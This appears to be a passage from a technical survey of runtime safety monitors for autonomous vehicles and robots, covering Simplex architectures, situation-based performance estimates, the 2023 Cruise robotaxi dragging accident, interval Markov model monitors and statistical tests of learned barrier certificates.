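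By the designers' rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In haze, the simulated car would have to stay below about 12 m/s. In dense fog, its lidar would reach only 1 m, short of the 3.9 m at which its nearest beam meets the ground, so the guarantee would not apply at any speed. The car therefore needs to measure visibility, which the design leaves to other methods.

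The theorem covers stationary obstacles and, by extension, those moving away, but not oncoming cars or a pedestrian who walks into the road.

Bansal and colleagues tested the geometric detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo. The scenes had 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, and an automatic comparison confirmed that the detector had found 7,402 of them. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that none had been missed, attributing them all to inaccurate labels or to an obstacle split into several pieces. The labels count the same vehicle again in successive frames, so there were far fewer than 7,565 separate obstacles, and none of the scenes contained fog. In a simulation below the speed limit, a car whose learned detector had failed did as well as one that braked from the start.

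*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the same approach to an air taxi. It adapts the detection limits to the aircraft and guarantees that an obstacle is detected when two consecutive lidar points come from it.

### Synergistic Simplex: using learned outputs in the monitor

A car with Perception Simplex may brake for an obstacle beside its lane, because the geometric detector has no information about lanes. The learned software has this information, but safety standards normally forbid a monitor from using unverified outputs. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) shows when a monitor can use such outputs without losing its guarantee.

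The analysis represents the driving software as a network of functions, with an arrow wherever an error in one function can cause an error in another. The monitor may use a learned output only if no chain of arrows connects it with the obstacle detector in either direction. For example, it may use lane detection but not an image-processing step that feeds the obstacle detector, since one error there could disable both the detector and its monitor. Functions that depend on the obstacle detector, such as a planner, are also excluded because their output would loop back into the monitor, and the analysis does not cover loops.

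Under this condition, a fault in the obstacle detector alone provably cannot make the car unsafe. The proof assumes correct lane detection, and its application to cars also assumes stationary obstacles, working sensors and a speed below the limit.

With lane information, the car brakes for a missed obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores missed obstacles elsewhere. The researchers tested this in a simulator with no other traffic, using ten runs per design and an obstacle that the learned detector had missed.

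| Design | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No design hit the obstacle beside the lane. When the obstacle was in the lane, both monitored cars stopped and never finished the route. The new design can also send the obstacle's position back to the planner, which can then find a way around it. In a separate simulator with a suitable planner, the car completed 29 of 39 runs. Nobody has yet tested both directions of communication in one system.

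Synergistic Simplex can be less safe than the older Perception Simplex when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane error makes the car's plan unsafe with probability 0.1, a missed obstacle does so with probability 0.5, and a lane error misleads the monitor with probability 0.4. If both faults occur, the formulas from Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues give a probability of an unsafe plan of 0.55 without a monitor, 0.10 with Perception Simplex and 0.28 with Synergistic Simplex. They correctly regard this case as outside the guarantee of either design, but a car with Perception Simplex would still brake for an obstacle that Synergistic Simplex had assigned to the wrong lane.

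### What a passed check supports

The checks in these systems support different claims.

| Check | Meaning of a pass | Error that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | The image resembles the training data | A wrong estimate from an ordinary image |
| Agreement | Two estimates differ by no more than a set amount | The same error in both |
| Proved detection limits | The detector has found every obstacle that meets the conditions | A hazard that is too low, too narrow or moving towards the car |

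An image's familiarity is the weakest evidence of whether the network's estimate is accurate. The network trained on images from 9 a.m. did better on the less familiar images from noon, so an alarm would have been unnecessary. Checking familiarity is still useful as a warning, particularly where no second source exists.

Agreement between the network and GPS bounds the network's position error only if the GPS error is also bounded. If the two estimates differ by at most 1 m and the GPS estimate is within 2 m of the truth, the network's error is at most 3 m. Proved detection limits give the most definite result, but only for a task as simple as finding a solid object. No comparable proof exists for the distance that TaxiNet estimates from an image.

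### Failures that affect both channels

Monitors that use different methods may still depend on each other. In the Collins design, the computer vision estimate resets the GPS position, and either of them supplies the starting value for the inertial estimate. These resets are necessary because small errors grow, and a steady sideways velocity error of 0.05 m/s amounts to 3 m after a minute. But if computer vision mistakes the edge of a shadow for the centreline and is 2 m off during a reset, the GPS estimate starts with the same error and may pass it on to the inertial one, so all three could agree on a wrong position.

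Synergistic Simplex has a similar weakness. Its independence condition covers errors that pass from one function to another, but not functions that fail at the same time. Lane and obstacle detection both use the car's cameras and lidar, and in the tested software a single learned model produces both outputs. An error early in that model could affect both. Under the condition, the monitor can't use that early step directly, but it can use the lane output that depends on it. The assumption that lane detection is correct rules out this case.

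Even two channels with no common parts can fail together, because the same conditions can be difficult for both. Suppose each errs 1% of the time in good light and 40% of the time in the dark, and it is dark 10% of the time. Each then errs 4.9% of the time overall. If their errors were fully independent, both would err together 0.24% of the time. If their errors are independent only within each lighting condition, both err together 1.6% of the time, nearly seven times as often.

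### Estimating performance by situation

Overall averages hide this effect, so engineers need separate figures for each set of conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) present a method for this in *CUBICS*. Engineers divide the operating conditions into situations, such as "rainy night", and count a component's successes and failures in each. With r successes and s failures, the estimated success rate is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), and the uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). With no data, the estimate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1.

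They applied this to a learned detector of people and vehicles in road images.

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The overall rate is almost no guide to performance in fog, even though it looks precise. The 25% is a rough figure because that row includes only 22 people, and Herd and colleagues suggest either collecting more data or keeping the system out of such conditions. The rates also weight every miss equally, although missing a nearby pedestrian is far more dangerous than missing a distant, mostly hidden one.

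If the car isn't certain which situation it is in, Herd and colleagues divide each observation among the possible situations. An observation that is 80% likely to come from a dry road and 20% from a wet one adds 0.8 to the dry-road count and 0.2 to the wet-road count. Wrong labels distort the estimates most where data are scarce, since a few clear-day successes mislabeled as foggy would noticeably raise the estimate for fog.

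Each observation also needs a correct answer to compare with the output. The road images came with labels, but a car in service would have to get them from later inspection or from another detector, whose errors would then affect the counts. The method gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so it reacts slowly if performance declines. It also assumes a constant failure rate within each situation. Defining situations more narrowly makes that assumption more plausible but leaves fewer observations of each. The effect of a cause that nobody listed, such as the aircraft's own shadow, is hidden in the average.

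## The Cruise robotaxi accident of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) underneath it. She survived with severe injuries. Pulling over was the car's fallback, meant to get it out of traffic after a collision.

Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that operated the robotaxi, hired a law firm to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. It filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and its published analysis has many redactions. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combines the timelines from the two reports and recommends assuming that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

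### From the green light to the final stop

The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. Both cars moved off when the light turned green. A pedestrian then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi.

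The table gives times relative to the robotaxi's impact. Most of the figures are from Exponent. Koopman read the first two speeds off one of Exponent's graphs.

| Time | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 s | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 mph |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
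| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | The software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops | 0 mph |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 s | A fault monitor orders it to stop | Slowing |
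| 8.8 s | It stops for good | 0 mph |

The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would leave the lane in time. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California's road rules on approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software also tracked the Nissan, and almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the predicted paths of the car and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they would hit each other.

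Whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian is disputed. Exponent calculates that it could have stopped in time if the software had ordered full braking when she landed in the lane, about half a second earlier than it did. Exponent also writes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because at that moment the robotaxi was about 23 m from the point of impact and travelling more slowly than when she landed 6.6 m ahead of it. The claim that the collision may have been unavoidable is more convincing for a human driver, who would typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and more than a second to brake.

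There is no such dispute about the second movement. Exponent states that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### How the software chose to pull over

Cruise's collision detection subsystem did much the same job as the monitor in a run-time assurance system. After detecting contact, it estimated the severity of the collision from the type of object and which side of the car had hit it. Depending on that estimate, the car stayed where it was or pulled over. No published source describes the subsystem or the pull-over as formally verified.

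On 2 October the subsystem correctly detected the contact and treated the object as a person. The robotaxi had tracked the pedestrian only intermittently after the Nissan hit her, and last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before hitting her itself. This did not affect the choice of response, because the subsystem treated any object, even an unidentified one, as a vulnerable road user unless it was a motor vehicle or another large object.

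But the subsystem recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit the pedestrian. It located the impact using the object tracks from just before the collision, when she was so low and so close that the car itself hid most of her from its lidar sensors. They could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, and the stored track did not match her actual position. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. The response to a side impact was an "outermost lane stop", which takes the car to the edge of the road.

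The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move even for that manoeuvre. But the edge of the lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software rejected the spot as a stopping place and drove on.

### Which premise failed

Exponent identified the car's incorrect conclusion that a side impact had occurred as the root cause of the second movement, and the map error as a contributing factor. It found no hardware or software component that failed to work as designed, and it ruled out the intermittent classification as a factor.

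In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) puts more weight on the rule for choosing a response, and calls it a problematic strategy to let the car move after any impact that may have involved a pedestrian. The two explanations are compatible, because the wrong position triggered the pull-over and the rule allowed that one error to set the car in motion. In effect, the rule depended on the assumption that a person hit by the side of the car would not be underneath it.

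The design was cautious when the type of object was unknown, but apparently not when its position was unreliable. VeriPhy's sandbox uses its fallback whenever a comparison comes out "unknown". With a similar default, the car would have treated any impact with a poorly tracked person as frontal and stayed still.

Several changes would probably have prevented the dragging, but they rely on different information.

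| Change | What it still relies on |
|---|---|
| Correct estimate of the side of impact | Tracking a person very close to the car |
| Correct map | The car already being in a permitted stopping place |
| Check for people under and beside the car before moving | Recognising part of a body from an unusual angle |
| No movement after hitting a possible person until a human agrees | Detecting the contact, and a human who can see enough |

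The correct map would have helped only by luck, because if the car had been in an inner lane and wrongly detected a side impact in the same way, it would still have pulled over.

### Information the car had but did not use

The robotaxi's left wide-angle camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Koopman suggests that its training data contained no images of legs protruding from under a car. The robotaxi had also tracked her until another car hit her a few feet away, and its anti-lock brakes had reacted when the front wheel ran over her. Koopman argues that a pedestrian who disappears from tracking in such circumstances is probably still close by, and that the software should have allowed for this.

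Unlike the icy road in the braking example, the trapped pedestrian changed the car's readings, but no check compared those readings with the decision to move.

The robotaxi finally stopped because of a monitor that continuously checked the car's own hardware and software for malfunctions. As the pedestrian's body obstructed the car, one rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others. After four seconds of movement, the accumulated difference put the car into a degraded state that required it to stop. According to Luu's notes on the investigation, the system had flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor. Without this alarm, the pull-over could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m). The diagnosis was wrong, but stopping was the right response to either a failed sensor or a trapped person.

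### Pulling over as a minimal-risk manoeuvre

Developers of automated cars call the intended result of such a fallback a minimal risk condition. The engineering association SAE defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the definition does not require the lowest possible risk. The robotaxi arguably met this definition when it first stopped.

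Pulling over clears the lane and makes it less likely that another vehicle will hit the stationary car. But the car has to move to pull over, which is safe only if nobody is under it or in its path. That is usually true in an ordinary breakdown, and the sensors can check most of the surroundings. It is much less likely to be true after a collision with a pedestrian, who may be too close for the sensors to detect.

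A fallback must be safe to execute from the state in which it takes over, which for a pull-over includes the position of everyone near the car. A navigation failure blocks an Auto GCAS recovery, but Exponent's published account describes no similar condition that would have blocked the pull-over when the object tracks were unreliable.

The robotaxi requested remote assistance but moved without waiting for an answer. Cruise's remote staff could advise a car that asked for help, but they did not drive the cars or supervise them continuously. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. If it had waited little more than three seconds after its first stop, the staff would have connected before it moved again, although they would have needed more time to assess the scene. Koopman recommends requiring confirmation from remote staff before a car moves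 after such a crash.

Delay also has drawbacks, because the stopped car blocks a lane and may be hit by other traffic. San Francisco officials had complained for months about robotaxis that obstructed streets and emergency crews. Koopman thinks this may explain why the car was programmed to move at once, but the investigation gives no reason beyond reaching a minimal risk condition. Still, the alternative to blocking the lane for a few more seconds was driving with a person under the car.

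### The recall

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered all 950 of the company's driverless systems. It describes a defect that could make the car pull over when it should have stayed still, after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. The remedy was an update to the collision detection subsystem. Cruise says that with the update the robotaxi "would have remained stationary" on 2 October.

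Cruise did not explain in the recall report what the new software checks. It may have improved the estimate of the impact's location, made cars stay still after more kinds of collisions, or added a search for people near the car. Any of these changes would fit the description, but each would leave different cases uncovered. The statement that the car would have stayed still therefore applies to one accident and does not establish the conditions under which the new rule is safe.

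Cruise estimated from driving records and simulations that, before the update, a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven just over five million miles. The chance of at least one such collision over five million miles is about 39% if the rate is one per 10 million miles, and about 5% if it is one per 100 million. The accident fits the higher rate better, but a single event is weak evidence. Koopman adds that rarity alone does not make a risk of severe harm acceptable, since road deaths are also counted per 100 million miles.

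The update also addressed only what happens after a collision, so the recall did not cover the robotaxi's acceleration towards the crosswalk or its failure to anticipate the Nissan's collision. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians (*ODI Resume*, 2023). NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) reports on 1,113 incidents involving a conflict with a pedestrian. Five were collisions, all of which happened despite the car taking avoiding action. NHTSA closed the case because of the recall and because Cruise had ceased operations.

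### Was it a repairable error?

Cruise treated the accident as a fault that it had found and fixed. In a statement reprinted in *Cruise updates 950 robotaxis with new collision detection software* (James, 2023), the company said it would probably file more recalls as its software improved. On this view, the accident reveals a badly specified response but little about the limits of monitoring.

Much of the evidence supports that view. The car's camera captured the pedestrian's legs, so its existing sensors could have supported a better check. A rule to stay still after hitting a possible person would not have needed the image. Cruise also reports that a software update alone would have changed the outcome. Nobody outside the company has published a test of that update, and because Cruise has closed, the update's record in service cannot show whether the claim is true.

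A later recall by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, suggests that the problem was not unique to Cruise. On 8 May 2025 an electric scooter hit an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco, and the rider fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move, but did not touch the rider. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a car that was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 m/s could lose track of a person lying next to it and drive off. Zoox updated all 270 affected vehicles within two weeks. Reuters' *Amazon's Zoox issues second software recall this month after San Francisco crash* (2025) reports that the update improves tracking of nearby pedestrians and prevents the car from moving when someone is close.

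Both faults were repairable, and neither shows that a monitor could not have detected the person, but both companies corrected their software only after an accident had exposed the missing condition. Cruise staff called the San Francisco scenario an "insane hypothetical", while Koopman considers it quite foreseeable that a collision could throw a pedestrian into another lane. He wants developers to use systematic hazard analysis to look for such cases before a car goes into service. A strict rule against moving after a collision would still miss some cases, because someone can end up on the ground beside a stationary car without any impact for the car to detect.

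## Monitors that estimate risk and test learned safety certificates

The Cruise robotaxi's software concluded that the collision was a side impact and acted on that conclusion. A monitor can instead assign a probability to each possible situation and raise an alarm when the risk is too high. This lets the monitor use weak evidence, but the result depends on the probabilities its designers supply.

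### A brake that may be degraded

Suppose a car's brake is either healthy or degraded, and the monitor can observe only whether each stop is unusually long. A degraded brake gives a long stop with probability 0.9 and a healthy one with probability 0.1. Among 1,000 such cars, 10 have degraded brakes. On the next stop, about 9 of those 10 cars and about 99 of the 990 healthy ones make a long stop. One long stop therefore raises the probability that a car's brake is degraded from 1% to 9/108, or 8.3%. A second raises it to 45%.

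This is a small hidden Markov model. The system is in one of several states that the monitor can't observe. It moves between them with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and each state produces observations with its own probabilities. The calculation above leaves out the possibility that a healthy brake wears out between two stops.

The monitor calculates risk by combining these probabilities with the danger in each state. If a degraded brake has a 20% chance of causing a collision on the next trip and a healthy one has a 0.1% chance, the risk after one long stop is 1.8%.

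The weak point is the initial 1%. If the designers know only that between 0.1% and 5% of brakes are degraded, then after one long stop the probability of a degraded brake is between about 0.9% and 32%, and the collision risk is between 0.3% and 6.5%. With an alarm threshold of 5%, whether the alarm sounds depends on the starting value. The starting value matters less with more evidence. After four long stops in a row, the probability of a degraded brake is at least 87% for any starting value in that range.

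### Learning the probabilities as ranges

In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026) build monitors from interval hidden Markov models, which give a range for each transition probability and each starting probability. The monitor calculates the highest risk that any model within these ranges would give, which is 6.5% in the brake example. Skurka and colleagues prove that if the true model lies within the ranges, this risk is never lower than the one calculated by an "ideal monitor" that knows the true probabilities. The ideal monitor can still be wrong about a particular car, because it has the same noisy observations.

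The ranges come from simulated runs in which the learner can see the hidden states. Each range starts out at almost 0 to 1, and the learner then averages its ends with the observed frequencies. If a state has occurred N times and a certain transition followed k times, the new lower bound is

(n × old lower bound + k)/(n + N),

where n is the weight of the earlier information, and the upper bound follows the same pattern. Suppose the range for a healthy brake wearing out starts at 1% to 99% with a weight of 5. If 2 of 100 healthy brakes wear out, the range becomes 2.0% to 6.6%. If new data fall outside the old range, the learner gives the old range less weight.

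Skurka and colleagues prove that the ranges converge to the true probabilities as the number of samples goes to infinity, if the learner uses the system's true set of states. This result guarantees little for any finite number of samples. If 200 of 10,000 brakes wear out, the range in the example shrinks to between 2.00% and 2.05%, but chance could easily produce 200 cases when the true rate is 2.2%. The true model would then lie outside the ranges, and the proof that the monitor never understates the risk would not apply. The simulator must also match the real system.

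The monitors were nevertheless mostly cautious in the experiments. One test simulates an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway. The monitor receives noisy vehicle positions and estimates the risk of a collision over the next 25 steps. The table gives error rates averaged over all alarm thresholds from 0 to 1. The missed-alarm rates are high because the average includes thresholds that hardly any estimate exceeds.

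| Monitor | Missed alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 72.5% | 16.4% |
| Interval model | 71.3% | 17.4% |
| Regression without a model | 74.8% | 16.5% |
| Neural network with conformal prediction | 38.3% | 50.3% |

The interval monitor comes close to the ideal one and errs slightly towards raising alarms. In another test, with one robot tracking another, a monitor that used single learned probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half of the runs, while the interval monitor almost always overestimated it. The interval monitor's false-alarm rate averaged 21%, compared with 17% for the other monitor.

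Skurka and colleagues also direct the simulator towards situations where the lowest and highest possible risks are still far apart. This reduced the average distance to the ideal monitor from 0.075 to 0.047 in one robot test, but made little difference in the airport test.

The method did worse when the researchers hid some of the system's variables from the learner, and the interval monitor sometimes underestimated the risk on a simplified board game. It also did worse on large models. On a more detailed airport model with 10,760 states, every learned monitor was far from the ideal one, and learning did not finish within 12 hours on a model twice as large.

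### Confidence in the assumptions behind a proof

Designers who have already proved a system safe can estimate at run time how likely it is that the proof still applies. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose a monitor for each assumption behind the proof and a rule for combining the monitors' outputs.

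The example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline on the seabed, using a forward sonar to detect obstacles, a side sonar to track the pipeline, and a neural network to steer. The proof covers a model of the vehicle and concludes that it will neither hit an obstacle nor lose the pipeline. Some of the proof's assumptions matter only at certain times.

| Assumption | Matters when an obstacle is detected | Matters when none is detected |
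|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is in a state that the proof covers | Yes | Yes |
| It responds to commands as modelled | Yes | Yes |
| Errors in the pipeline's distance and direction are bounded | Yes | Yes |
| The error in the obstacle's distance is bounded | Yes | No |
| The detected obstacle is real | Yes | No |
| The detector has not missed an obstacle | No | Yes |

If the monitors give each assumption a 95% chance of being true and the assumptions are independent, the chance that all six hold is 74%. With no obstacle detected, only four matter, and the chance rises to 81%. But the assumptions are rarely all independent. Murky water, for example, can make the detector miss an obstacle and spoil its distance estimates. If we don't know how the four assumptions depend on each other, the chance that all four hold could be anywhere from 80% to 95%. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore monitor assumptions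 about the same component together.

As in the icy road example, a violated assumption doesn't always lead to an accident. A strong current may push the vehicle off its modelled course but away from the obstacle. So the confidence in the assumptions is a lower bound on the probability of safety. If the assumptions hold with probability 80%, and the vehicle stays safe in 60% of the cases where they fail, its chance of staying safe is 92%. An alarm based on the 80% would often be unnecessary.

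Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, work out when this gap is small. The model must account for most of the real system's safe behaviour, and breaking the assumptions must usually lead to failure. A proof that assumes noiseless sensors does not meet these requirements, because its assumptions would be false on almost every real run, safe or not. Proofs that allow for more conditions are more useful to monitor but harder to complete.

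They also measure overconfidence separately from overall error. If the assumptions hold in only 80% of the cases in which a monitor reports 90%, it is overconfident by 10 percentage points. If they hold in 95% of those cases, the monitor is underconfident, which is an error in the safe direction. In tests on an underwater vehicle and a simulated hill-climbing car, the combined monitors predicted safety violations better than any individual monitor.

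### Certificates for systems with random disturbances

The proofs behind ModelPlex rest on invariants, which rule out leaving the safe set under the modelled behaviour. For a machine subject to random disturbances this is often impossible, and designers can only limit the probability. A barrier certificate does this with a function B of the system's state that meets three conditions:

1. B is never negative.
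2. B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
3. From any safe state, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than its present value.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most B's starting value. If it were higher, the average of B over many runs would eventually exceed that value, which the third condition rules out.

For example, a robot might move along a ledge with positions numbered from 0 to 10. It stops if it reaches a dock at 0 and falls off if it reaches 10. Each step takes it one position either way with equal probability. If B is the position divided by 10, its expected change per step is zero, so B is a valid certificate, and a robot starting at position 1 falls with probability at most 10%. If wind makes 60% of the steps go towards the edge, B rises by 0.02 per step on average, which violates the third condition, and the true probability of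 falling from position 1 is 34%.

Barrier certificates are a type of supermartingale certificate, whose expected value must stay level or fall at a stated rate. Some supermartingale certificates show that a system will reach a goal. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot 10 units from its target. At each step it moves forward by 0.01 or, with 25% probability, slips back by 0.01. Its expected progress is 0.005 per step, so its distance from the target can serve as a certificate that falls at that rate. On a gentle slope where the robot slips 31% of the time, expected progress drops to 0.00375. This is below the stated rate, so the certificate is invalid, although the robot will still arrive.

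Designers increasingly train neural networks to serve as certificates. The training data may leave out the states where the third condition fails, and the real environment may differ from the simulated one. Giacobbe and colleagues describe a way to test a certificate during operation, and *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes another. Neither method needs a full model of the real system's motion.

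### Evidence that accumulates step by step

A single rise in B proves nothing, since even a valid certificate often rises by chance. Both methods therefore keep a running score of the evidence against the certificate. The score starts at 1, and each new observation multiplies it by

1 + λ × (change in B beyond what the certificate allows).

The formula describes a bet that the certificate is wrong, and the stake λ determines how much one observation affects the score. The monitor has to choose λ before the observation arrives and keep it small enough that the score can't become negative. If the certificate is valid, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so no choice of stakes makes the score grow on average.

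By Ville's inequality, the score then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so a monitor that raises the alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long it runs. If every observation multiplies the score by 1.2, the alarm comes after 17 observations. With an ordinary statistical test that has a 5% false-alarm rate, the risk grows with repetition, and 20 independent tests of a valid certificate would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

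For the robot on the slope, Giacobbe and colleagues rescale the change so that a slip counts as +0.75 and a forward step as −0.25. With a stake of 0.4, a slip multiplies the score by 1.3 and a forward step by 0.9. At the expected slip rate of 25%, the average multiplier is 1. The score would typically reach 20 after about 40 steps if the robot slipped half the time, and after about 310 steps at a slip rate of 31%.

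The stake strongly affects how quickly the monitor detects a violation. Cao and colleagues base it on recent changes in B and set it to zero when B has mostly been falling, so that a long good period does not wipe out the score. Giacobbe and colleagues run several staking rules side by side, some giving more weight to recent observations and others to observations from nearby states, and add up the results. They also hold back part of the initial score for new bets, because the early bets may have lost almost everything before a violation begins.

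### What the 5% limit covers

The guarantee limits alarms raised when the certificate is valid, but not missed violations, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. Cao and colleagues state that a system may move towards danger without triggering an alarm if its motion remains statistically consistent with the certificate. In the ledge example, such a system would be the one robot in ten that falls without any wind.

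The share of alarms that are false can be much higher than 5%. Suppose 1% of certificates are invalid, and the monitor raises an alarm for 80% of those and 5% of the valid ones. Only 14% of the alarms then come from invalid certificates, because invalid certificates are rare. For the same reason, the brake in the earlier example was probably healthy despite one long stop.

In Cao and colleagues' method, the limit also applies to each run separately, because the score returns to 1 at the start of every run. With a valid certificate, 100 runs could produce five false alarms on average. The designers could raise the threshold from 20 to 2,000 to keep the probability of any false alarm over all 100 runs below 5%, but at a multiplier of 1.2, an alarm would then take 42 observations instead of 17.

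A limit on missed violations requires further assumptions. Giacobbe and colleagues prove one for violations that persist. If the expected rescaled change is at least ε at every step and never exceeds 1 in any single step, a monitor with a constant stake of ε/2 raises the alarm with probability at least 1 − γ within

(8/ε²) × ln(1/(δργ))

observations, where δ is the false-alarm limit and ρ is the score assigned to that stake at the beginning. With ε = 0.05, δ and γ both 5%, and ρ = 1, this comes to about 19,200 observations, or 16 minutes at 20 per second. Silence for that long is good evidence against a persistent violation of that size. It is not evidence against a smaller or shorter one, and halving ε quadruples the time.

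### Detection rates and delays

Giacobbe and colleagues tested their monitors on simulated control systems for which they could calculate exactly when the certificate was violated. The table shows how many of 50 runs led to an alarm from each monitor. The numbers in brackets are median delays, counted in observations from the first violation. They are given only where at least half of the runs led to an alarm.

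| Change to the system | Observations with a violation | All past data weighted equally | Recent data favoured | Nearby states favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating 8% weaker | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Heating 12% weaker | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Bursts of water into a tank, 35% of steps | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bursts of water into a tank, 45% of steps | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Controller 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
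| Controller 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

In the heating example, the certificate failed only at some temperatures and held on average over the run, so a monitor that pooled all its data never detected the violation, while one that compared similar states detected it in every case. When the controller was 5% weaker, the certificate was violated at every step, but random noise hid the violation from each monitor in more than half of the runs. Giacobbe and colleagues found no weighting that was best for every system.

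Cao and colleagues ran their monitor 1,000 times from each of 1,000 starting states in each of four test cases. With two valid certificates and a threshold of 20, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%. With two invalid certificates, the alarm rate exceeded 5% from about 80% of the starting states.

They compared this with a simpler monitor that divides the current value of B by its starting value and raises the alarm at 20. In the invalid cases, its alarm rate exceeded 5% from only 18% and 24% of the starting states. This monitor can miss failures because the ratio may never reach 20. On the ledge, for example, a robot that starts at position 1 has B = 0.1, and B has reached 1 when it falls, so the ratio is only 10 and the monitor raises no alarm.

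An alarm also does not necessarily mean that a run will become unsafe. In both invalid cases, 47% of runs raised an alarm. In one, a disturbance broke the certificate, but no run became unsafe. In the other, 43% of runs became unsafe, and stopping the system at the alarm reduced this to 23%.

### A test on a robot arm

Cao and colleagues also monitored π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action policy from the company Physical Intelligence, in a simulator. This kind of policy is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. For each task, the researchers trained a barrier function on 20 normal runs.

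They then introduced six faults. Four rotated the arm's motion commands, and one of those four also suppressed small movements. The other two pushed the hand with a constant force. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its joints.

| Result in 180 faulty runs | Without the stop | With the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Left the workspace | 83 | 19 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 10 |

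In one run with the wine bottle, the alarm stopped the arm at step 154, 2.6 seconds before it would have left the workspace at step 206. Many of the remaining failures happened too fast for the method. In some, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, less than two seconds, before enough evidence had accumulated.

These results come from a more sensitive setting than the 5% rule. The researchers allowed a false-alarm rate of 10% and lowered the threshold early in each run, which raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms to about 27%. In this setting 19 runs left the workspace, compared with 40 under a constant threshold at the 10% level and 65 under a threshold that started high and fell during the run.

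None of the 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm, but a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10% would still produce that result about one time in twenty. The guaranteed limit applies only if the learned barrier function is valid for the normal robot, which nobody has proved. With the weaker of the two forces, half of the 30 runs raised an alarm even though the arm would have stayed inside the workspace in all of them.

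Stopping the arm leaves the task unfinished, so Cao and colleagues used data from additional faulty runs to correct the policy's commands. With the corrections, the arm completed the task in 101 of the 180 runs and left the workspace in only one.

The monitor took only 0.43 milliseconds per step, but it relied on 134 exact values from the simulator, including the position of every object. A robot in a kitchen would have to estimate those positions from its cameras, and an error in the estimates could be mistaken for a change in B or hide a real one.
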